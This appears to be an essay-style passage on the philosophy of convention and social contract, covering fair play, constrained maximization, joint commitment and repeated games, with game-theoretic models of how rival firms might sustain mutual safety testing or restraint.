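Rawls gave the principle a more exact form in 1964, which Takikawa (2012) quotes in *Free Riders Play Fair*. It applies to a scheme of cooperation that is just and benefits everyone in it, but that works only if nearly everyone cooperates and requires some sacrifice from each person. Anyone in the scheme could also go on enjoying the benefits without doing his part, as long as the others did theirs. Under these conditions, a person who has accepted the benefits has a duty to do his part. This situation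 is close to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and the duty applies to the person who is tempted to take the benefits without cooperating.

Robert Nozick objected with a story about a public address system. Some neighbours use it to broadcast music, jokes and news, and they assign each adult in the neighbourhood a day to run it. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed the programme. Nozick thinks you do not have to give up your day when it comes, partly because a day of your time may be worth more to you than a year of occasional entertainment. His deeper reason is that people cannot create a debt by conferring benefits that nobody asked for. If I give you a book you never wanted, I may not then take its price from your wallet.

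The philosopher A. John Simmons replies that accepting a benefit is more than receiving it but less than consenting to the scheme that produces it. Someone who calls an ambulance has accepted the benefit of having one, even if he never agreed to pay for it. The neighbour at the window has done much less, so Nozick's story is not a counterexample to the principle. But Simmons's distinction also limits the principle, because it is hard to say when someone has accepted a benefit he cannot refuse, such as the safety a police patrol brings to everyone on his street.

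George Klosko therefore drops the requirement of acceptance. He argues that people owe their share of a fair scheme if the benefits are worth the burden and indispensable to an acceptable life, as national defence and law and order are. Simmons answers that the size of the benefit should not matter if the wrong is taking advantage of other people's sacrifices. Simmons seems to be right about the principle Hart and Rawls had in mind. Klosko may still have found a good reason for paying taxes, but it depends more on how much people need the benefits than on fair play.

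The same distinction between receiving a benefit and accepting it applies to the firms. If careful testing gives the public confidence in a whole industry, a firm that skips its tests benefits from the confidence its rivals have earned. The firm can't avoid this benefit, so it has not obviously accepted it. But if it cites the industry's safety record in its advertisements, it is seeking the benefit, and its rivals have a much stronger complaint.

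Takikawa attacks the principle itself by trying to show that free riders can play fair. In his example, three people are in a boat that moves only if at least two of them row. If two row, each of them gets 2 and the passenger gets 6. If all three row, each gets 3, and if nobody rows, each gets 1. A lone rower gets 0. When two are rowing, a rower who stopped would get 1 instead of 2, and a passenger who started would get 3 instead of 6, so this is an equilibrium. Takikawa adds that it is inefficient for all three to row. On a single trip this is true only of the total, which is 9 rather than 10, because the two rowers would each be better off if the third helped. But if the three take turns being the passenger, each averages 3⅓, which is better for all of them than always rowing together.

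Takikawa is right that fairness doesn't require everyone to contribute every time. An army that drafts some people by lottery can be as fair as one that drafts everybody. But a person who draws an exempting ticket has done what the scheme required, so this is hardly a counterexample to the principle of fair play. Takikawa also makes the bolder claim that someone in a rowing boat may fairly keep the passenger's seat just because he sat there first. It is hard to see why the rowers should accept this if they had no chance to take the seat themselves. The example also depends on the boat not needing everyone to row, whereas restraint between two rival firms needs both, because each is half of the industry.

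Lewis himself relies on fair play. In *Convention* he says that each speaker should recognise an obligation to be truthful in return for the benefits he has had from the truthfulness of others. He thinks this obligation usually agrees with the speaker's interests, since people normally want others to share their beliefs, but that in exceptional cases it is the speaker's only reason to be truthful. His later paper "Languages and Language", in Gunderson's *Language, mind, and knowledge* (1975), grants that truthfulness is a social contract "among decent men" and holds that it is also a convention. An assignment for UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014) asks whether decent people then have two different reasons to be truthful, or one reason that can be looked at in two ways.

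In *Convention*, Lewis counts any obligation that a person accepts as part of that person's preferences. As Amadae points out, this allows him to say that people who act from duty are still doing what they prefer. It also makes explanations based on preferences less informative. If a firm tests because its managers think it would be unfair not to, we can represent this as a higher payoff for testing, but the managers' belief about fairness is still what explains why the firm tests.

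### Constrained maximization

David Gauthier tries to answer the question without appealing to fairness as a separate motive. He is one of the contract theorists who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, want to derive moral reasons from non-moral ones. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that a person who cares only about his own aims does better if he is disposed to keep to mutually beneficial arrangements, even when he could gain by breaking them. Gauthier considers this a better answer to Hobbes's Foole than Hobbes's own.

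Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always makes the choice that gives him the highest payoff. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone he takes to be another constrained maximizer and defects against everyone else, so people he recognizes as straightforward maximizers can't exploit his restraint.

Whether the disposition benefits those who have it depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions. Suppose people meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma in which someone who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player *c* and mutual defection gives each *d*, where 0 < *d* < *c* < 1. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *m*. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer,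 the constrained maximizer mistakes the other for a cooperator and is exploited with probability *e*. In every other case both defect.

A constrained maximizer can count on *d*, plus the gain from cooperating with his own kind, minus the loss from being exploited:

*d* + *rm*(*c* − *d*) − (1 − *r*)*ed*

A straightforward maximizer also starts from *d* and gains only when he exploits someone:

*d* + *re*(1 − *d*)

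The constrained maximizer does better when the first total is larger than the second. Rearranging the terms gives the condition:

*m*/*e* > (1 − *d*)/(*c* − *d*) + (1 − *r*)*d* / [*r*(*c* − *d*)]

If mutual cooperation is worth 2/3 and mutual defection 1/3, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, so the condition becomes *m*/*e* > 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, *m*/*e* must be greater than 3, which means cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other when they meet as to be exploited when they meet a straightforward maximizer.

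For example, if *m* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.2, constrained maximizers average about 0.43 and straightforward maximizers 0.40. If *e* rises to 0.3, constrained maximizers do slightly worse than straightforward maximizers, averaging about 0.42 compared with 0.43.

The required ratio rises as cooperators become scarcer. It is 5 when they make up a quarter of the population and 11 when they make up a tenth, and it stays above 2 even when almost everyone cooperates. With *m* at 0.8 and *e* at 0.2, people who practise restraint do better than those who don't only while more than a third of the population practises it. If people copy whoever is doing better, the share of cooperators will keep falling once it drops below a third. Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan had a similar worry about institutions, that a few self-seekers can lead everyone else to behave as they do.

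The most serious objection is that even if this calculation is right and it is advantageous to be a constrained maximizer, defecting still brings a larger benefit when it is time to cooperate. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so that the robber's threats can no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, but that does not make his actions under its influence rational. In the same way, a disposition to cooperate could be worth having even though individual acts of cooperation are irrational.

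Gauthier replies that a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have. He thinks a theory on which it is rational to adopt a disposition but not to act on it would undermine itself. Many game theorists reject this revision of the ordinary idea of rational choice. Binmore, for example, holds that only an equilibrium can serve as a social contract. Parfit's example seems to me a real difficulty for Gauthier's reply.

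Even so, an explanation of restraint may not need the reply. If people have the disposition, and others can detect it well enough, they will cooperate whether or not philosophers call each act rational. The more practical problem is that *m* may not exceed *e* by enough, since a straightforward maximizer has good reason to pass himself off as a cooperator. Gauthier answers that people are "translucent" to each other, somewhere between transparent and opaque, and that cooperators have a strong motive to get better at spotting impostors. He may be right about people who know each other well, but his argument doesn't guarantee that strangers can detect each other's dispositions well enough.

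The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wider disagreement about how much good faith a theory should assume. Some theorists want social rules that would work even if everyone were a knave. Others reply that people who can trust each other would find such rules wasteful and rather silly. Hobbes's sovereign is designed for a population with no constrained maximizers, while Gauthier's argument requires a population that already has a fair number of them.

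### Joint commitment

Each of these answers gives the individual a reason to comply: a penalty, a duty or a useful disposition. Gilbert starts instead from what people do together. In her best-known example, two people are out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to call him back, but would have no such right against a stranger who happened to be walking alongside at the same speed.

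Gilbert attributes the difference to a joint commitment. The two walkers have committed themselves, as a body, to walking together. People create such a commitment when each openly shows readiness to join and all of them know this. They do not need to promise anything or even speak. Once the commitment exists, no one can cancel it alone, and each owes it to the others to do their part.

A joint commitment directly explains why someone should comply. If I decide to go running tomorrow, I have a reason to go unless I change my mind. But I can't free myself from a joint commitment just by changing my mind, because the decision was not mine alone. So I still have a reason to comply when I discover that I would gain by breaking it.

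Defenders of Lewis will object that a commitment can affect what a person does only if he cares about keeping it, which makes it one of his preferences. Amadae describes this as a deep divide between two views of action. On one view, desires explain everything people do on purpose. On the other, people sometimes act because a rule requires it, as when they alphabetize a list without considering what they will gain from each correct placement. Gilbert's reply would have to rely on the second view, which is plausible for the walkers because they would probably feel bound to each other before thinking about their interests.

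It is less clear that large groups ever make joint commitments. Hume ridiculed the idea that people consent to a government by failing to leave the country, and a critic could similarly doubt that millions of strangers have made a joint commitment. Gilbert answers that the parties need not know each other personally, as long as it is common knowledge that people in the population have openly expressed their readiness to commit. This makes joint commitments possible in large groups, but anyone who claims that one exists still has to show that people expressed this readiness. Like Lewis's oligopolists, two firms that each test because they see the other testing are not jointly committed. They would be if they had openly undertaken to test together, and a firm that then skipped its tests would owe its rival an explanation.

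## Where the two concepts coincide and where they come apart

Whether a regularity is a convention depends on what each person wants once nearly everyone follows it. Whether it is a social contract depends on how people rank general compliance against general non-compliance. These are separate comparisons, so a regularity can be both, only one, or neither. Together, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma provide examples of all these cases, as long as the players in the prisoner's dilemma are strangers who can't retaliate because they will never meet again.

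| | Social contract | Not a social contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Convention** | Everyone hunts stag | Everyone hunts hare (disputed) |
| **Not a convention** | Everyone cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma | Everyone defects in a single prisoner's dilemma |

Hunting stag together is a convention because each hunter wants to stay and wants the other to stay. Both also prefer it to chasing hares, so it is a social contract too.

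In "Languages and Language", Lewis also counted truthfulness as both a convention and a social contract, each by comparison with a different alternative. Speaking English is a convention because the same people could have spoken Welsh, and it is a social contract because they could have had no common language. In a passage from *Convention* that Amadae quotes, Lewis says that someone who tells the truth when he would rather lie is not conforming to a convention on that occasion. Truthfulness is still a social contract in that person's society.

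Strangers who regularly cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas have a social contract but not a convention, because each wants the other to cooperate but would rather defect.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, but it is neither a social contract, since both players prefer mutual cooperation, nor a Lewis convention, since each wishes the other would cooperate. Amadae compares each player to a country at war that has done as well as it could against the enemy's bombing, but would have done better if the enemy had surrendered. It is not even a broad convention, because both players would defect whatever they expected the other to do.

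In the table, the state of nature for each game is the other option in that game. A worse baseline could change the entries in the right-hand column. For example, two firms that skip their tests may still refrain from burning down each other's factories, so their present conduct is a social contract relative to a state of nature in which they do.

### How a sense of fairness can turn a contract into a convention

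Lewis thought a social contract could become a convention through the obligations it creates. People who benefit from a contract come to feel that they owe compliance in return, and this changes their preferences so that, in Lewis's words as quoted by Amadae, "our social contract is a convention after all".

For example, suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma would feel bad enough about exploiting a cooperating partner to take 3 off his payoff of 5, but would feel nothing about defecting against a defector. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 2, less than the 3 he gets from mutual cooperation, so each player wants to cooperate if the other does. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of the 1 he would get by defecting.

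Hobbes's penalty applied to every defection, so it made cooperation the dominant strategy. This feeling only deters people from taking advantage of those who comply, so the players still need assurance that others will comply, and they will stop cooperating if they lose it. People may also not have the feeling at all.

### Is catching rabbits a convention?

In the first chapter of *Convention*, Lewis says that if stag hunters always split up to catch rabbits, this is a convention too. A stag hunt fails if anyone deserts it, so each hunter prefers to catch rabbits if even one of the others does. Lewis insists that this is a coordination equilibrium, though he admits it is not a good one.

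He is right under his first definition, which required a coordination equilibrium. When both hunters chase hares, if one switched to stag, his payoff would fall from 1 to 0 and the other's would stay at 1, so neither would be better off.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seumas Miller argues that hunting hares is not a convention on Lewis's final definition. The fourth condition of that definition requires people to want others to conform as well as themselves. A hare hunter wants to hunt hares if the others do, but he does not care what they do, because he catches his hare either way. Lewis's first definition allowed this indifference, since it required only that nobody be better off after a change.

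Lewis's own *Reply to Jamieson* makes it difficult for him to say that "prefers" was meant loosely and includes indifference. Jamieson had asked why it is not a convention to have children by copulation instead of artificial insemination. Lewis answers that many people would rather copulate even if most others used artificial insemination, so they lack the required preference for conforming to the alternative. He adds that the practice would also fail to be a convention if many people simply had no preference. By the same standard, the hare hunters' indifference disqualifies hare hunting.

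Lewis's 1975 account of language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, leads to the same result. It requires people to prefer general conformity to slightly less than general conformity. A hare hunter loses nothing when someone else hunts stag instead, so hunting hare does not meet this requirement.

Miller uses this result to object to Lewis's fifth condition, which requires an alternative regularity about which people would have the same kind of preference. If hunting hares is the only alternative to hunting stag, and it doesn't qualify, then under this condition hunting stag is not a convention either. But hunting stag together seems to be a clear example of one. Miller concludes that a convention need not have another convention as its alternative.

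There is also a way to keep Lewis's requirement. He says in *Reply to Jamieson* that a single suitable alternative is enough, and real hunters have more than two options. They could hunt stags in the northern woods or the southern woods, and each would want everyone to go wherever the others went. If they hunt in the north, hunting in the south is the alternative convention, and hunting hares is only the state of nature, just as Babel, where there is no common language, is for speakers of English. The puzzle arises because, in a game with only two options, hunting hares has to be both the alternative convention and the state of nature.

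Amadae reports that Lewis denied that Hobbes's social contract was a convention, because its only alternative was the state of nature. Lewis accepted Rousseau's as a convention, because he regarded hunting hares as a good enough alternative to hunting stag. This distinction comes after his final definition of convention in the book and is hard to reconcile with it. Amadae doubts that the difference between Hobbes and Rousseau matters much here, since most societies could live under a variety of constitutions.

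Gilbert has a different objection to the hare case, which Amadae describes in a note. A cautious hunter may choose hares because they guarantee him a payoff of at least 1, while a stag hunt could leave him with nothing. He would make this choice whatever he expected the others to do, so mutual expectations do not explain it. This is a good point about cautious hunters, but others may hunt hares only because they doubt that their partners will turn up for the stag. Their choice alone doesn't show which kind of hunter they are, but only the doubtful ones would change their behaviour if they gained enough confidence in each other.

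If hunters do rely on their expectations, hunting hares is at least a broad convention, because each would lose by switching alone and different expectations would have sustained the stag hunt. Miller seems right that it is not a Lewis convention, though it narrowly fails to be one. If each hunter cared even slightly whether his neighbour ate, he would want him to hunt hares too instead of waiting alone for a stag and going hungry, and hunting hares would then meet the fourth condition. A hunter who enjoyed being better fed than his neighbour would want him to wait for the stag.

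### Adding competition

Competing developers are more like the hunter who wants to be better fed. Suppose two firms can each hold back a product until it is shown to be safe or race to release it. Each firm would most like both to hold back, but if it races, it would rather the other held back.

| | Hold back | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a competitive stag hunt. If both firms hold back, a firm that started racing would drop from 4 to 3 and its rival from 4 to 0, so neither firm wants to race or wants the other to. If both race, a firm that stopped alone would drop from 2 to 0, so mutual racing is also stable. Its rival would rise from 2 to 3, so each firm wants to keep racing but wants the other to stop.

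Mutual racing is a broad convention, because each firm would hold back if it expected the other to. It is not a Lewis convention, because each firm wants its rival to hold back. Dressing alike was not a Lewis convention for the same reason among people who wanted a badly dressed minority to sneer at. The hare hunter differs from the racer in being merely indifferent to what others did.

Each firm needs to be fairly confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds, whereas in the ordinary stag hunt *p* only had to be above one half.

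A little rivalry is enough to produce this ordering in the ordinary stag hunt. Suppose each hunter subtracts a fraction *k* of the other's payoff from his own, because he cares about coming out ahead. Hunting the stag together is then worth 2 − 2*k* to each, and hunting hares together is worth 1 − *k*. A hunter who takes a hare while the other waits for the stag gets 1, and the one who waits gets −*k*. If *k* is one quarter, these payoffs are 1.5, 0.75, 1 and −0.25, which gives the same ranking as in the firms' table. If *k* is more than one half, the ranking changes, because taking a hare while the other waits is then worth more than hunting the stag together.

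| Weight on the other's payoff | Resulting game | Confidence needed to hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | Ordinary stag hunt | Above 1/2 |
| *k* between 0 and 1/2 | Competitive stag hunt | Above 1/[2(1 − *k*)] |
| *k* between 1/2 and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | No confidence is enough |
| *k* above 1 | Deadlock | No confidence is enough |

When *k* is one quarter, the required confidence is two thirds, as it was for the firms. As *k* approaches one half, the required confidence approaches certainty. Two groups of rivals could therefore face the same dangers and rewards, yet only one could sustain restraint as a convention, because members of the other cared more about their lead.

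Mutual restraint in the competitive stag hunt is a social contract because both firms prefer a payoff of 4 to one of 2. It also meets Lewis's fourth condition, since each firm wants both to hold back. But as before, it fails the fifth condition if racing is the only alternative, because racers do not want each other to race. In Lewis's terms, the game has only one proper coordination equilibrium, so it is not a coordination problem.

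One of Lewis's examples suggests a solution. Two people want to meet at any of three places, and each gets 1 if they do. Each also likes to visit a fourth place alone, which gives the visitor 0.5 and the other person nothing. If both go there, each gets 0.2. Both going to the fourth place is therefore an equilibrium in which each wishes the other had gone elsewhere. The payoffs 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 have the same order as 4, 3, 2 and 0, so the fourth place corresponds to racing. Lewis still counts this as a coordination problem because the two could meet at any of the other three places.

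Restraint can also take several forms. Two firms might test their products against either of two published lists of hazards, and each might want to use the same list as its rival so that customers could compare the results. Testing against one list would then be the conventional alternative to testing against the other. This satisfies Lewis's definition, but it makes the choice of list the conventional element, and it is harder to explain why the firms test at all. Miller's view is more useful here. If the alternative only has to be stable, racing counts as one, and mutual restraint is a Lewis convention in every other respect. Gilbert goes further in a 1981 paper, whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, and argues that conventions need not rest on coordination problems in Lewis's sense.

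Whether people want each other to conform also affects how credible their promises are. A firm that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if it doesn't, so it has a motive to promise restraint it does not intend. Its rival knows this and may discount the promise. A hare hunter in the ordinary game has no motive to mislead, since he gets 1 whatever the other hunter does.

In *Rationalising conventions*, Miller (1990) argues that it is not enough for people to want to conform if others do and to believe that others will, because that belief also needs a justification. He thinks the justification requires both a preference for general conformity and what he calls procedures. A person adopts a procedure by choosing a whole set of future actions at once. Firms that hold back in the competitive stag hunt have the required preference, and a firm that decides once to test all its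 future products has adopted something like a procedure.

### Restraint that does not depend on the others

A firm may also hold back regardless of what its rivals do, perhaps because it expects to lose money on the product even if nobody else sells one. If every firm is in this position and prefers universal restraint to universal racing, their conduct fits the definition of a social contract. But that preference does not explain their restraint, since each firm would hold back without it. Unconditional restraint can therefore be explained without a convention or a social contract.

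Lewis imagines a group in which everyone swears publicly to follow some regularity no matter what happens. As with the campers' agreement about firewood, the regularity may become a convention only later, when the oath's influence has faded.

Restraint that has become a habit can still depend on what others do, even if it looks unconditional. Lewis says in *Reply to Jamieson* that people eat soup with a spoon by habit and rarely think of doing anything else. But the habit lasts only because they expect others to use spoons and prefer to eat as others do. He says that if he expected everyone to pour soup into their mouths through funnels, alternatives would occur to him at once. Similarly, if a firm has tested its products for so long that nobody discusses the practice any more, it might quickly start discussing it if a rival stopped testing.

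Whether one firm's unconditional restraint is enough to secure the other's depends on the game. In the competitive stag hunt, a firm that is sure its rival will hold back does best to hold back too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, it does best to take advantage of its rival's restraint and collect 5. A firm that publicly binds itself to restraint may therefore prompt its rivals to hold back too, or it may just lose its market to them.

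### Three tests

While everyone complies, these kinds of restraint can look exactly alike. Three questions about each party help to tell them apart:

1. Would it keep to the restraint if the others stopped?
2. Would it gain by stopping alone?
3. Does it prefer that all comply rather than none?

A party's restraint is unconditional if it answers yes to the first question. If every party answers no to the first two questions, and they know this about each other, the restraint is a convention. If every party answers yes to the third, the restraint is a social contract relative to a state of nature in which none of them complies.

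| Restraint | Continue if the others stopped? | Gain by stopping alone? | Prefer all to none? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the competitive stag hunt | No | No | Yes | Convention and social contract |
| In a single prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes | Yes | Social contract only |
| Where one firm would prefer an open race | No | No | Not that firm | Convention only |
| Under an oath to comply come what may | Yes | No | Yes or no | Unconditional restraint |

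The second question must cover all the consequences of stopping, including retaliation. A firm that stops may profit for a month but lose more over the following years. We don't need a separate question about whether each party wants its rivals to comply, since competitors normally welcome each other's restraint.

Restraint can be a convention even when one of the firms would prefer an open race. Suppose a large firm expects to win such a race, which it values at 5, and values mutual restraint at 4. Racing alone is worth only 3 to it, because the public would blame it for any accident, and holding back alone is worth 0. Its rival has the same payoffs as the firms in the competitive stag hunt. Neither firm gains by racing first, and neither wants the other to race while it holds back, so their restraint can be stable. But the large firm would be pleased if both abandoned restraint at once,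 and it has good reason to look for an event that would let them.

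## What keeps restraint stable

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both rivals prefer mutual restraint to none, but each would gain by abandoning it. Their restraint will last only if something removes that gain, and often this is the response each expects from the other. Lewis describes a case in which this expectation restrains even enemies who think it their duty to stamp out each other's beliefs.

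### A treaty between enemies

In *Mill and Milquetoast*, Lewis (1989) asks why people should tolerate opinions they consider dangerous. John Stuart Mill had tried to list benefits of toleration that both sides of any dispute could accept, such as a lower risk of suppressing a truth by mistake. Lewis imagines an Inquisitor who accepts everything on the list but also believes that heresy leads to eternal damnation, which makes the benefits trivial by comparison. The heretics think his creed is just as harmful. Both sides want what is best for mankind, and each concludes that it should suppress the other if it can.

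If one side could win easily, it would have no reason to hold back. Lewis therefore supposes that they are about equally strong. Each side then ranks the outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

1. It suppresses the other side, which continues to tolerate it.
2. Both sides tolerate each other.
3. They fight, and either might win.
4. It tolerates the other side, which suppresses it.

A player in a prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes in the same order. But the best outcome, in which one side attacks and the other doesn't fight back, isn't really available here. The other side will fight back, so whoever abandons toleration gets a war they might lose.

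Suppose victory is worth 10 to the Inquisitor, mutual toleration 0 and defeat −20. If he has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, so he prefers toleration. If he has a 70% chance, war is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so he prefers to fight. He prefers war whenever his chance of winning is above two thirds. Both sides can believe their chances are that good, though at most one can be right, and they will then fight a war that at least one of them should have avoided.

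The Inquisitor is also less willing to fight if he expects to do well in peace. If he expects to win many converts under toleration and so values toleration at 2, even a 70% chance of victory is not enough to make him fight. Lewis points out that both sides can share this optimism, since each may think the truth has an advantage in open competition.

When both sides prefer toleration to war, each does best to tolerate the other as long as the other tolerates it, so conditional toleration is an equilibrium. War is also an equilibrium, because a side that stopped fighting alone would let the other win. These two equilibria match those of the firms in the competitive stag hunt. Lewis says the sides might reach toleration by negotiating, by one side moving first and inviting the other to reciprocate, or by drifting into it. He calls the result a treaty in every case, even if nobody has written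 anything down.

The treaty does not require trust, but Lewis adds the condition that neither side can secretly prepare for "a surprise breakout". If secret preparation would raise the Inquisitor's chance of victory from 50% to 80%, attacking would be worth 8 − 4 = 4 to him, and he would break the treaty. His oath would not stop him, because he believes that winning would save souls.

Suspicion alone can start the war. The victim of such an attack would have only a 20% chance of winning, so its expected payoff would be 2 − 16 = −14, compared with −5 if it started an open war at even odds. A side that would otherwise keep the peace does better to strike first once it thinks the chance of a surprise attack is above 5/14, or about 36%. Hobbes's moderate people attack out of the same fear.

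Lewis also warns against exceptions, even ones that seem sensible, such as those for groups too weak to threaten anyone or for especially dangerous opinions. Groups grow, shrink and merge, and people would argue endlessly about which cases the exceptions covered. A side could pass off a violation as an exception, or mistake a permitted act for a violation, and nobody could tell how well the treaty was working. Lewis accepts the few exceptions that experience has shown to be safe, but thinks it foolhardy to try new ones. By the same reasoning, firms will probably find it easier to keep an understanding to test every product than an understanding to test only the risky ones.

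### Repeated play and the time it takes to detect cheating

The treaty holds because retaliation comes before the attacker has won. Rivals who meet repeatedly can also retaliate, but only after the cheater has made some profit. How quickly they must retaliate to deter cheating depends on how much the cheater cares about the future.

Suppose the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section face the same choice in every round. Each gets 3 if both test and 1 if both skip, and a firm that skips while its rival tests gets 5. Each firm tests until it discovers that the other has skipped, and skips from then on.

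Let *d* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It reflects impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. For example, if a firm values next year's profit at 95% of this year's, and the market has a 10% chance of disappearing by then, *d* is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

A firm that always tests gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). If it starts cheating and its rival takes *k* rounds to find out, it gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round:

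5(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) + *d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*)

Testing is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᵏ, which gives the condition:

*d*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

The top of the fraction is what the cheater gains in each round before discovery, and the bottom is what it loses in each round when discovery ends its advantage. The longer cheating goes unnoticed, the more patient the firms have to be:

| Rounds before discovery (*k*) | Smallest discount factor that deters cheating |
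|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Anything that exposes cheating sooner, such as the inspections that people have proposed for AI companies, therefore makes restraint easier to sustain.

The payoffs matter as much as the delay. Teaching American History's *Reflections on the Commons* describes two herders who share a meadow. Each makes a profit of 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if neither does. If only one limits his herd, he loses 1 and the other makes 11. Without a binding contract, they will overgraze if they choose only once. But if they share the meadow year after year and notice overgrazing within a year, restraint is stable as long as *d* is at least 1/11, or about 0.09. The threshold is this low because a herder who cheats gains 1 once and then loses 10 every year after.

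Permanent punishment also hurts the firm that inflicts it, which gets 1 in each round instead of 3. Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, agrees with the economist Martin Shubik that the threat to punish for ever is implausible. A shorter punishment can work if the firms are patient enough. If the other firm discovers the cheating after one round, the cheater has gained 2 and then loses 2 in each round of mutual skipping. Punishment for *n* rounds is therefore enough if *d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ is at least 1. If *d* is 0.8, two rounds are enough, and if *d* is 0.6, three are.

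Tit-for-tat, the copying rule in Verbeek's two-farmer example, is also milder. Taylor proves that two firms following this rule are in equilibrium if neither would gain by always defecting or by defecting in every other round. With the firms' payoffs, a firm gains nothing by always defecting if *d* is at least one half. But a firm that defected in every other round would alternate between 5 and 0, and it would gain by this unless *d* is at least two thirds. Permanent punishment can therefore deter some firms that are too impatient for tit-for-tat to deter, because a firm that cheats once can't return to cooperation and cheat again.

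### When there is no later round

If both firms know which round will be the last, none of these threats works. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both firms will defect then. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore gains them nothing, and Taylor extends the argument back to the first round. The conclusion depends on each firm reasoning this way and expecting the other to do the same. Flood and Dresher's colleagues, who knew they would play a hundred rounds, did not defect in all of them.

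A defection that settles the contest for good is a more serious problem. Suppose a firm that cheats drives its rival out of business and goes on earning 5 in every round. It gets 5/(1 − *d*) by cheating and 3/(1 − *d*) by testing, so it will cheat no matter how patient it is. This is like letting *k* grow without limit in the earlier condition, since *d*ᵏ then falls towards zero for any *d* below 1.

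Deterrence fails when the defector keeps its prize and nobody can respond. The end of the game is not enough by itself to make deterrence fail. If cheating ruined the market for everybody, so that the cheater got 5 once and nothing afterwards, a firm with a discount factor above 0.4 would still prefer to test.

In an intermediate case, cheating has a probability *q* of eliminating the rival before it can respond, and otherwise comes to light after one round and brings permanent punishment. Testing is then at least as good as cheating only if *d*(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/2. If *q* is one quarter, *d* must be at least two thirds. If *q* is one half or more, no amount of patience is enough. Hobbes's answer to the Foole was also weakest in such cases.

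### What the folk theorem leaves open

Several game theorists independently discovered in the early 1950s that repetition can sustain a very wide range of behaviour, a result called the folk theorem. If players repeat a game indefinitely, any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least the payoff they could secure if the others tried to keep it as low as possible. In the firms' game this minimum is 1, so the theorem covers mutual testing, mutual skipping and many outcomes in between.

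According to Binmore's *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), mutual restraint is stable only if the players are patient enough, expect to keep dealing with each other and can easily monitor each other. He gives the example of diamond traders in Antwerp, who hand stones to each other for inspection without written contracts. They rarely cheat because the others would stop dealing with anyone they suspected. Among people who know each other well, the punishment is usually much milder, such as a slightly gruffer greeting.

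The theorem shows that restraint is possible, but not that rivals will practise it. Suppose *d* is 0.6. Permanent punishment can then sustain steady testing, which is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5 to each firm. But by Taylor's conditions, taking turns exploiting each other is also an equilibrium. The firm that exploits first gets about 7.8 in total and the other about 4.7, so the first firm prefers taking turns to steady restraint. Ruling out equilibria that another outcome would improve on for everyone doesn't help, because many usually remain and the players rank them differently. Binmore thinks that people evolved a sense of fairness to choose among them.

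The theorem also does not settle whether the players will carry out their threats. After one firm cheats, both would do better to resume testing than to skip their tests for years. If each expects the other to forgive cheating, the threat will deter neither of them.

### Contract by convention

Suppose each firm chooses one of two plans for the whole repeated game. It can test until it catches its rival skipping, or it can always skip. If *d* is 0.8 and cheating comes to light after one round, the total payoffs are:

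| | Test conditionally | Always skip |
|---|---|---|
| **Test conditionally** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **Always skip** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

A single round is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the whole series is now a competitive stag hunt. Taylor makes the general point that when these are the only plans and the players care enough about the future, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, another name for a stag hunt. Neither firm gains if it alone gives up conditional testing. Permanent skipping is also stable, and like mutual racing, it is now a broad convention.

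A more patient firm also needs less assurance that its rival will cooperate. In this example, a firm should choose conditional testing if it thinks there is more than one chance in seven that its rival will do the same, because it gains 6 if the rival does and loses 1 if the rival does not, since it can protect itself after the first round. If *d* falls to 0.6, the chance has to be above one half, and as *d* approaches one half, the firm has to be almost certain.

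The political scientist Russell Hardin calls this kind of cooperation "contract by convention". The parties get the benefits of a contract without making promises or needing a court, because each complies on the condition that the others do. Hardin also argues that each party wants both to comply and to have the others comply. Lewis used the same pair of preferences to distinguish coordination equilibria from other equilibria.

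Taylor agrees that when mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, it is also a coordination equilibrium. But he denies that this gives anyone a second reason to cooperate. I may want you to cooperate, but if you care only about your own payoffs, my wish doesn't affect you. Hardin replies that I will want to give you a further incentive if I can easily do so. Taylor objects that the game contains no such option, and that Hardin cannot add one whenever he needs it.

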